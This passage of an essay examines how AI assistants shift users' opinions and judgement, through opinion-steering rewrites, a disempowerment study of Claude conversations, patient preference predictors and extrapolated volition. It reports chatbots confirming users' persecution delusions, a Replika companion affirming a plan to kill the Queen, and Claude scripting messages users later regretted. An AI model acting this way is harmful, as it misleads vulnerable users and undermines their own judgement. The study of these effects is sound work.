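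### Many writers and one assistant

A single assistant can also influence millions of people in the same direction, even if nobody intends it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to write or improve social media posts while keeping the original author's meaning. The models still tilted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and models from different families mostly tilted them the same way. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that people's revisions of their own essays changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while AI revisions changed it more and in a common direction. Röttger and colleagues found that assistants made people sound more opinionated, but it isn't clear that they always do.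 In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, extensive use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a small tilt can grow. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, it becomes a weighted average of the opinion the person started with and the opinions in their neighbours' posts, after an AI has rewritten them. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into

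*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion it pulls everyone towards, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.50 and gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.2, and that the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. These numbers are invented. One rewrite takes a post from 0.50 to 0.53, but people then read one another's rewritten posts, adjust their opinions and post again. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, so the total shift is nearly three times the size of a single rewrite. It is as if everyone had the same extra neighbour, who never changes their mind.

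Naaman tells Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this would be hard to do covertly with a chatbot. They estimated that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would change a vote on basic income by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. One point could decide a close election, but the interval also includes zero effect.

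Nora's desire for abolition isn't any less her own because a million other people acquired it in the same way, but she loses a way of checking it. If she had picked up a strange idea from one friend, she could have tried it out on the others, and some of them would probably have disagreed. If they all write with the same assistant, they may agree with her because it shifted their opinions too. An AI looking for wishes that people share could also mistake this agreement for independent support.

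## Users who hand personal decisions to a chatbot

In the writing experiments, researchers secretly told the assistant which side to take, but outside the laboratory people often ask a chatbot to take a side and then do what it suggests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

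### How the researchers rated conversations

The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by leading them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the environment against their own values. Or they might see the forest accurately and care about it, but ask the chatbot to draft a public comment because they are short of time, and submit one that doesn't express their position.

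Losing a skill doesn't by itself disempower a person. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is not disempowered, and someone who defers to a doctor needn't be either.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. To protect users' privacy, the researchers relied on a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading the conversations in this sample.

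Two of the scales mostly measure how much users delegate. On the scale for value judgements, "none" means Claude helped the user clarify their own values, and "severe" means the user systematically left moral judgement to Claude. On the scale for actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions across different parts of life is severe. The scale for beliefs depends more on Claude's answers, which range from giving accurate information to confirming delusions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following rates, as shares of all conversations.

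| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

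These ratings are rough. When a person also rated 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, and severe cases are so rare that a few mistakes could change their estimated rate considerably.

Even low rates can mean many conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each of them had one conversation a week, and the rates for Claude applied, about 920,000 conversations a week would have severe potential to distort beliefs, 570,000 to distort value judgements and 200,000 to distort actions. Many people have more than one conversation a week, so the totals could be much higher. But the rates come from another company's product and from models that have since been replaced. Claude's users also do a lot of programming, and ChatGPT's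 users may discuss a different mix of subjects. The estimate therefore gives little more than an order of magnitude.

### Messages that people regretted sending

In one group of conversations, people asked Claude what to say to someone they were romantically interested in. Claude wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and advised on timing, such as waiting three or four hours before sending one. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges.

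In another group of about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. The summary of these cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative, not exact quotations. Some of the messages made a quarrel worse or led the other person to block the sender.

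Nobody had tricked these users into delegating. They asked for scripts and verdicts, and usually accepted them with little resistance.

Opus 4.5 found signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. It found no cases in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. The method may have missed such cases because it depends on what people reveal in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might, like Nora, see nothing to complain about.

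The logs also end when the user closes the window. Someone who sends a message on Tuesday and regrets it on Friday may tell a friend and never mention it to Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. But good outcomes can be missing for the same reason, since a shy man who sent Claude's draft and is now happily married has no reason to go back and report it. The logs also don't show what the user would have written alone. People regret messages they write themselves too, and Claude's draft may sometimes have been better than what the user would have sent without it.

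### Thumbs up

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied the same scales to more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three scales, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

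Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. The rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so more frequent talk about relationships doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of what they rated.

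Ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. They often do this through a preference model, which learns to score answers as people would. Sharma and colleagues tested one with 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general. So the preference model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

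### Delusions that a user and a chatbot build together

Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that some delusions belong to a process that includes both the person and the chatbot. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 spent weeks telling Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, avenging historical British atrocities. Sarai affirmed this, called him "well trained" and treated the plan as workable. That December he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

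Osler relies on theories of distributed cognition, which include the extended mind thesis. On Osler's view, thinking can be spread across a person and their surroundings to varying degrees, depending on factors such as how much information passes between them, how long the connection lasts, how much the person trusts the aid and how personal it is. Otto's notebook scores highly, and a metro map he used on a visit of a few days would score lower. A chatbot companion that someone confides in for weeks also scores highly, and none of these factors requires the resulting beliefs to be true.

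A chatbot can contribute to such a delusion by introducing a mistake, such as a false detail in a memory, which the person then builds on. It can also affirm and elaborate a delusion the person already has, as Sarai did. Osler thinks chatbots are unusually seductive because they help people store and develop their thoughts, as a notebook might, but also reply like another person, so their agreement feels like confirmation. When a married couple remember a holiday together, each adds details and sometimes corrects the other. A chatbot that always agrees gives the same feeling of a shared memory without the corrections.

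The Claude conversations show a similar pattern. In severe cases, users said they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". Their stories grew more elaborate over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Most of those who came to believe such things and acted on them expressed no regret. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether their beliefs would have grown without Claude.

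Someone who shares Rupert's view could accept all this and still say the delusion was in Chail's head and the chatbot merely reinforced it, just as a friend who encouraged him would have been an accomplice rather than part of his mind. Whichever description is right, his case shows that close coupling doesn't make the result part of a person's will. His wish to kill the Queen apparently depended on a false belief about who he was, so he would probably have given it up if that belief had been corrected, just as Fred would have withdrawn his request for box A. Sarai's constant agreement made correction less likely.

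Chail had a clinical diagnosis, and few people's conversations with a chatbot lead to a break-in at Windsor Castle. But Osler also uses "delusion" loosely, for stories people tell about themselves that no longer match the facts. Ruth could develop such a delusion by complaining about her brother every evening to an assistant that always took her side.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, some people who ask for code want to learn programming and others don't. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also help them find support elsewhere. Claude should also avoid flattering people or trying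 to make them dependent, and should help them reason well for themselves.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency among its five basic values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

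The revised Spec also discusses regret, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The passage warns against optimising for immediate approval and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can raise that possibility and help them think about it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Yudkowsky asks human helpers for similar restraint.

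Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI says that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since most people would agree that it is better to wait. A harder case is a man who is asking for his fortieth message to the same girlfriend, is pleased with the other thirty-nine, and says he has always hated writing. On reflection, he might well endorse his reliance on the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If he does want to defer, a model that tried to protect his will by insisting that he write the message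 himself would be overriding it.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

A thumbs up is weak evidence that a decision came from the user's own will. People often give one before they know how the advice will turn out, and the users who had adopted false beliefs gave one too. Shaw and Nave also found that people were about as confident in a chatbot's wrong answers as in its right ones.

People who regret a message do know more than they did when they approved it, like Fred after he has opened the box. But regret depends heavily on how things turned out. Suppose Ruth's letter hurts her brother so much that he stops calling. She may wish she had never sent it, and may even say that it wasn't really her, which is a convenient thing to say about a message that has gone badly. If he had called that evening to say she was right, she might have been proud of the same words. His reaction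 doesn't show whether their father's right to know was her own reason for objecting to the secret.

The low ratings from users who had acted against their values aren't conclusive, because Opus 4.5 identified these users partly by whether they expressed regret, and people who said they regretted a message were unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up. Immediate regret also isn't necessarily more considered than immediate approval.

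A person can regret the result of a message without disowning the reasons for sending it. A man whose declaration of love fails may wish he hadn't sent it and still mean every word. Another man might win his girlfriend back with a message hinting that he would fall apart without her, then feel ashamed because he would never have said that himself. His shame is better evidence about his volition than the first man's regret, because he objects to the message even though it worked. The logs would seldom include cases like his, since people whose messages work have little reason to complain to the chatbot.

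Later regret is therefore better evidence than approval at the time if the person would have felt that regret even if things had gone well. Having no regrets proves little, as the users with false beliefs show. One way to separate a person's reflection from their reaction to the results is to ask them before there are any results. If Ruth leaves the draft overnight and dislikes it in the morning, before her brother has read it, his reaction can't be the reason.

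## AI that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose

A patient in a coma can't approve, reconsider or regret a treatment decision, so somebody else has to work out what she would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

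The usual rule for deciding on behalf of an incapacitated patient is substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate, often a close relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts this with the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. An AI might answer the question well, but that would not settle whether acting on its answer respects the patient's will.

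### How often relatives are right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical scenario, such as a breathing machine if a stroke left them in a coma. They then ask a relative to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Random guessing would be right half the time on yes-or-no questions. The surrogates' accuracy was 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health and 58% when it involved dementia.

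The same review found that a single informal conversation about the patient's wishes didn't make surrogates more accurate. Some of their mistakes may come from projecting their own wishes onto the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people considered invented patients, and those who would want life support themselves were more likely to recommend it. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also found that about 30% of patients change their minds unpredictably, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

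### How the personalised predictor would work

The bioethicists Rid and Wendler had earlier proposed a predictor based on a large survey. It would have estimated S's wishes from the answers of people of her age, sex and background. Critics objected that this tells us about people like S, not about S. Earp and colleagues' version uses a language model adapted to one person, in roughly these steps:

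1. The patient, ideally while she can still decide, says which of her records the predictor may use. Otherwise her surrogate gives permission.
2. Its developers collect emails, blog posts, past treatment decisions and perhaps transcripts of conversations with her doctors. They can add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in a series of trade-offs. Relatives can help fill gaps.
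3. They fine-tune an existing language model on this material, which means training it further so that it keeps its general command of language but writes more as she would. They can give medical material more weight by running the model through it more times than through, say, her purchases.
4. Someone describes her condition to the model, which estimates the treatment she would choose, how she would want the decision made, and how sure she would be.
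5. Her relatives and doctors consider the estimate along with everything else they know, and they make the decision.

### Tests of predictors

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested systems that do part of this task. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used ordinary machine learning on survey data to predict whether people would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. They did the same for kidney transplants in *Can AI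 Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to make CPR decisions for them.

| Test | Whose choices | Correct predictions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | up to 70.6% | better than the participants' partners |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% with 28 sample answers | 53% with five sample answers |
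| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% with five sample answers | 75.5% with one sample answer |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 people, five decisions each | 75% | 71% for a rule that treats everyone alike |

The synthetic patients are computer-generated, based on real patients' survey answers. GPT-4's predictions of their choices show that it can pick up a pattern of priorities from a few examples, but real patients may be less consistent.

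Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement, but the agent predicted only about 75% of participants' choices. Participants made each decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, then said whether the recommendation matched what they would want. They said yes in 65 of 75 cases, but in nine of those they had just chosen the opposite, which leaves 56 correct predictions. According to the published table of choices, answering "CPR" for everybody in the two milder scenarios and "no CPR" in the three worse ones would have matched 53. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that the agent's information about each person added little.

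In those nine cases, the participants may have learned something from the agent's reasoning, or they may just have been persuaded by it. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, quotes the 86.7% figure and describes the predictor being developed in Singapore as a "co-pilot" for deliberation. A co-pilot can succeed by changing someone's mind, but that change can't count as a correct prediction.

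Language models don't always make the best predictors. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), seeing 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's later decisions. A simple model fitted to the same 20 predicted 82% of the later ones correctly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found that language models did no better than a linear formula, even when they could read people's explanations of their choices. But both studies concern priorities among other patients, which may be easier to put in a formula than wishes about one's own death.

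The best-known evidence on predicting individuals comes from outside medicine. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used the interviews to make a language model answer surveys as each person would. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy of this kind would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% predicts 68% of answers correctly, the same as the surrogates. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that Park and colleagues put each interview directly into the model's prompt rather than fine-tuning it on years of emails. Earp and colleagues now suggest that an interview about medical values could be another basis for their predictor, and the Singapore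 project also relies on structured questions about scenarios.

A model may be able to predict some of a person's choices without any information about that person. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. So a personalised predictor could be right about S largely because it captures what most people want, and relying on that is what the critics disliked about the survey.

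### Getting the answer right and respecting the person

On the critics' strictest view, a decision for an incapacitated patient should rest only on reasons and evidence that she considered or would have considered. Her age and sex would hardly meet this standard. Her emails come closer, but some critics object that a machine still can't appreciate the reasons behind what she wrote.

Earp and colleagues reply that this objection holds a machine to a higher standard than a relative. Suppose S's husband remembers her saying she would never want tube feeding, but doesn't know why. Few people would think he failed to respect her by following her words. Patients often can't explain their own preferences, and surrogates who have had no such conversation with the patient have to guess.

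The reply shows that a decision can respect S even if nobody understands her reasons. But the husband in this example is passing on a decision that S made, not guessing. If they had never discussed it and he judged from her character, he would be in much the same position as the predictor, and people accept such guesses mainly because somebody has to decide. The predictor would then be no worse than the husband, but that wouldn't make either guess an exercise of her will.

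Even if a model could predict a voter's choice perfectly, an official who filled in her ballot accordingly would take her vote away from her. An unconscious patient has no present choice to take away, so prediction is much easier to defend in her case. But she may have chosen earlier how others should decide for her. Earp and colleagues argue that if people are free to accept or decline the predictor in advance, its use becomes an act of self-determination. In a study they cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates don't know the patient's wishes.

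Advance permission carries less authority if it covers whatever the predictor might recommend. Unlike Ulysses, who knew what he was ordering his sailors to do, someone who signs up for a predictor at 40 can't know what it will recommend at 75. Ballantyne and Style suggest that the predictor draft an advance directive, a document stating the patient's wishes, for her to correct and approve while she still can. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion, which avoids the problem. The decision would then be hers, as long as she read the draft critically enough, which most people don't do when they read an AI's version of their political opinions.

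People also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient always refused drips because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, one of their commentators, that the aim should be treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between a decision and a volition. But all the tests described above score a predictor against the choices people actually make, so a predictor that correctly discounted a patient's fear would get a lower score.

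Marchegiani thinks the predictor is the wrong tool in any case. If S wrote in her emails what she would want, her family would do better to read them, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she didn't, the model fills the gap with views common among other people, and may express them in her voice. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and show them word for word, with their date and source. The proposal doesn't address cases where S never mentioned feeding tubes but many of her small remarks suggest the same choice. A search tool could find those remarks, but someone would still have to infer her choice from them.

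### When an assistant wrote half the messages

Both tools rely on the assumption that the patient's messages are her own words. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper whose assistant drafted the letter to her brother, has a severe stroke at 60. In this invented example, her file contains 400 messages that bear on illness and treatment. She typed 200 of them, and her assistant drafted the other 200, which she sent with few changes.

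Of the 200 messages Ruth typed, 60 lean towards continuing treatment as long as possible and 140 towards comfort. Her assistant tends to encourage people to explore every option, so 160 of its 200 drafts lean towards treatment. A predictor that followed the majority of all 400 messages would recommend treatment, because 220 of them (55%) favour it, although only 30% of Ruth's own messages do. If the assistant had favoured treatment in only 40 of its drafts, the total would have been 25% and the predictor would have recommended comfort, so the recommendation depends on which assistant Ruth used.

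Fine-tuning a real language model could produce the same kind of error. It might make the error worse, because the model learns from every word instead of counting messages. If the assistant's drafts are twice as long as Ruth's own messages, each draft has twice the weight, and the figure rises from 55% to 63%.

Assistants do differ in this way. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) asked four models to recommend treatment for invented patients and scored the recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The models' default scores ranged from 2.0 to 3.5. If the predictor is built on the same model as the assistant, its defaults may lean the same way as the drafts, and the agreement would look like confirmation. Ruth's brother might tell the doctors that she would hate to live like this, and they might then show him a confident statement to the contrary that sounds like her.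 An AI that extrapolated the wishes of a whole population could make the same mistake about millions of people, few of whom would have a relative there to object.

Recording who wrote each passage would fix part of this. Messaging software could store which passages Ruth typed, which she accepted from the assistant and which she edited. Before training, developers could then leave out the assistant's drafts or give them less weight, and the figure would return to 30%. They couldn't do this afterward, because fine-tuning mixes all the text together. Marchegiani's search tool could show the author of each passage beside its date. The software could also store Ruth's instructions to the assistant and her changes to its drafts. If she had repeatedly deleted "we'll keep fighting", those deletions might be better evidence of her wishes than anything she sent.

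But knowing who wrote a sentence doesn't show whether Ruth agreed with it. She may have read one draft three times and meant every word, and sent another without reading past the first line. Leaving out all the drafts would discard the ones she meant, and could also make the remaining messages less representative of her. People are likely to ask for help with the messages they find hardest, so Ruth's own typing might be mostly appointment times and jokes, while the assistant wrote nearly everything about her father's last months.

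The label "typed by Ruth" also has limits because, as in the writing experiments, an assistant can shift people's opinions even if they type every word themselves. A record of keystrokes would not reveal that influence. The problem is not entirely new, since doctors and nurses write most of a medical file. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that such records reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients.

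It would help more to ask Ruth directly while she can still answer, with the assistant switched off, and to ask again every few years in case she has changed her mind. Earp and colleagues include such questionnaires among their possible sources. Ruth's questionnaires might be the only part of her file where she answered the question herself.

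## Extrapolating the volition of people who think with AI

A patient preference predictor succeeds if it names the treatment Ruth would actually have chosen. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would instead work out what she and everyone else alive would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish they were. An AI that followed CEV would correct some of the mistakes that a predictor copies. Whether it would correct the mistakes people pick up from an AI assistant depends on the kind of mistake and on where the AI draws the boundary of a person's mind.

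### From billions of minds to one set of wishes

In outline, the AI would do the following:

1. It builds a model of each living person's mind, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It improves the models. The aim is to approximate what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year, or let you grow up for another fifty years. The people in the models also influence one another, because nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
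3. It works out a range of possible results for each person instead of a single answer.
4. It looks for wishes that many of these improved people share and few strongly oppose.
5. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters alone.

According to the Arbital entry, only three kinds of change count as improvements in the second step: knowing more, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. The step isn't a forecast, because people's views could get worse over a thousand years as well as better, and the AI's own actions would affect them.

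Yudkowsky illustrates the last of these with a story about Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by his earlier decision, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

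Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a result:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, for reasons that nobody can calculate.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self, as in the case of Fred and the two boxes.

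All three weaken the case for acting on a wish, especially a wish to bring something about rather than prevent it. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules for weighing wishes before he finished the essay. He wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace the whole procedure, and a built-in need for compromise could prevent that. CEV is therefore a starting procedure, used first to find out what people would want in its place.

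Yudkowsky expects better information to produce more agreement, since many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) doubts this, and objects that CEV treats an imagined, idealised state as a truer reflection of human values than the messy preferences people express now. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its forerunners, also doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent, and says the AI must not force agreement. If the critics are right, CEV would mostly do nothing, unless something else had already made people agree.

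### Otto's brain and Ruth's assistant

To model each person, the AI needs to determine what belongs to that person's mind, and a readout of the brain may not be enough. Yudkowsky lists people with Alzheimer's disease, infants, and people with brain damage as hard cases. If an AI extrapolated only such a person's own wishes, it might find that the person lacked the moral and social complexity to want what others would call a rescue. This is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity as a whole instead of granting each individual a separate wish.

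Otto has Alzheimer's disease too, but in Clark and Chalmers's story he can still want things, and he keeps some of what he knows on paper. An AI that read only his brain could think he is more confused than he is. Suppose that five years ago he wrote, "I want my niece Clara to have the piano," and has since forgotten it. Suppose also that his neighbour has added the forged entry that gives the piano to the man next door.

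Ruth, the bookkeeper, can serve as an example of a heavy AI user. Suppose she has taken every difficult decision to her assistant for twenty years. It stores her appointments and a list of her long-term aims, which she reviews with it each January. She has also come to rely on how it weighs considerations.

An AI that wanted to extrapolate their volitions could treat the notebook and the assistant in four ways:

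- **Brain only.** It models what is in the person's head and nothing else.
- **Coupled system.** It models the person and the tool together, as one mind.
- **Records as evidence.** It models the person alone, but uses the tool's contents to work out what the person is like.
- **The person's own rule.** It lets the person's extrapolated wish decide what counts.

The last option comes from Yudkowsky's essay, where people's volition is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included before working out Fred's volition. But Yudkowsky was writing about desires in Fred's head. Applying the clause to tools, and comparing it with the other three options, goes beyond what he or the philosophers of the extended mind have written.

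An AI that reads only Otto's brain won't find the museum's address there, but it knows where the museum is and adds that to its model of him. It can also tell the modelled Otto what his notebook says about Clara, but learning that he once wanted something won't necessarily make him want it again. He may remember how she used to play and immediately want her to have the piano, or he may feel nothing. With Ruth, the brain-only approach leaves out the software but keeps twenty years of its effects on her. The approach can therefore miss part of Otto's will and wrongly count some of the software's effects as Ruth's own.

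If the AI models Otto and his notebook as one coupled system, it preserves his wish about Clara as a wish. It also counts the forged entry as his, unless it requires that Otto endorsed an entry in the past. Ruth's case is worse because, if the assistant is part of her, an AI aligned with Ruth is partly aligned with a company's product, and an update could change her volition while she slept. Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that people usually portray humans and AI as separate systems whose values need aligning, but here the two would overlap.

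It might help to separate, as Gertler does, the argument that outside processing can be part of a mind, as with a calculator that someone keeps clipped to them, from the argument that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Counting the calculator as part of the person's mind would be harmless, because extrapolation already gives people more computing power than any calculator. But the assistant's processing includes judgements about what matters. If the extrapolating AI let the assistant think faster and for longer, the result would contain more of the assistant's judgement, not more of Ruth's.

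An AI that used the records as evidence would read them as a biographer reads letters. It would handle forgery well, because the neighbour's entry is evidence only about the neighbour. It could also learn more about Ruth from what she deleted from the assistant's drafts than from the drafts themselves. It would have more trouble with the entry about Clara's piano, which is excellent evidence of what Otto wanted five years ago. If nothing in his brain still inclines him that way, he may no longer have that wish, and CEV extrapolates living people as they are now, not their earlier selves. Anyone who thinks the notebook is part of Otto will say that the AI has left out part of who he is now.

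Using the person's own rule for what counts avoids having to settle that dispute. Otto would surely want the AI to count his notebook and ignore the forgery. Ruth might want her list of aims to count but not the assistant's way of weighing them, and somebody else might want nothing on their phone to count. But someone still has to decide whether Ruth should answer with the assistant's help or without it, because she might say that its judgements are hers only when it helps her answer.

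Yudkowsky discusses this kind of circularity in general terms. You can't ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser without already having a definition, but you can ask which one you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved self choose again, and repeat until the answer stops changing. By the same reasoning, the person's own rule needs one of the other three approaches for its first round. Yudkowsky also warns that different reasonable starting points may lead to different final definitions of volition, each best by its own standard.

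It is probably safest to model Ruth alone in the first round, using her records as evidence and telling her how the assistant has influenced her. Starting from the coupled system would let the assistant influence whether it gets a say. Otto would lose little if he were first modeled without his notebook, because he would presumably put it back in the second round. This approach works least well for someone so dependent on the assistant that she can hardly answer without it.

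### What better information would correct

Most of the facts Ruth leaves to her assistant hardly affect the extrapolation. If the assistant gave her the wrong rents for the other city, an extrapolating AI that knew the right ones would correct them. *Position* (2026), which argues for giving AI fixed standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, notes that CEV presupposes accuracy, since it asks what people would want if they knew more. Private facts are the exception. If Ruth told only the assistant what her father said in his last week, and then forgot it, the extrapolating AI could restore it only from the assistant's records.

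CEV doesn't presuppose honesty in the same way. According to *Position*, a CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. Ruth and her brother disagreed about this kind of deception when he wanted to keep their father's illness from him. Even an exact prognosis wouldn't settle whether their father ought to be told.

People take on an AI's opinions almost as readily as its factual claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's agreement with the AI rose by 16.7 percentage points when they were checking facts and by 15.2 points when they were evaluating opinions. Extrapolation would undo the changes in factual belief wherever the AI was wrong, but it has no similar way to undo the changes in opinion.

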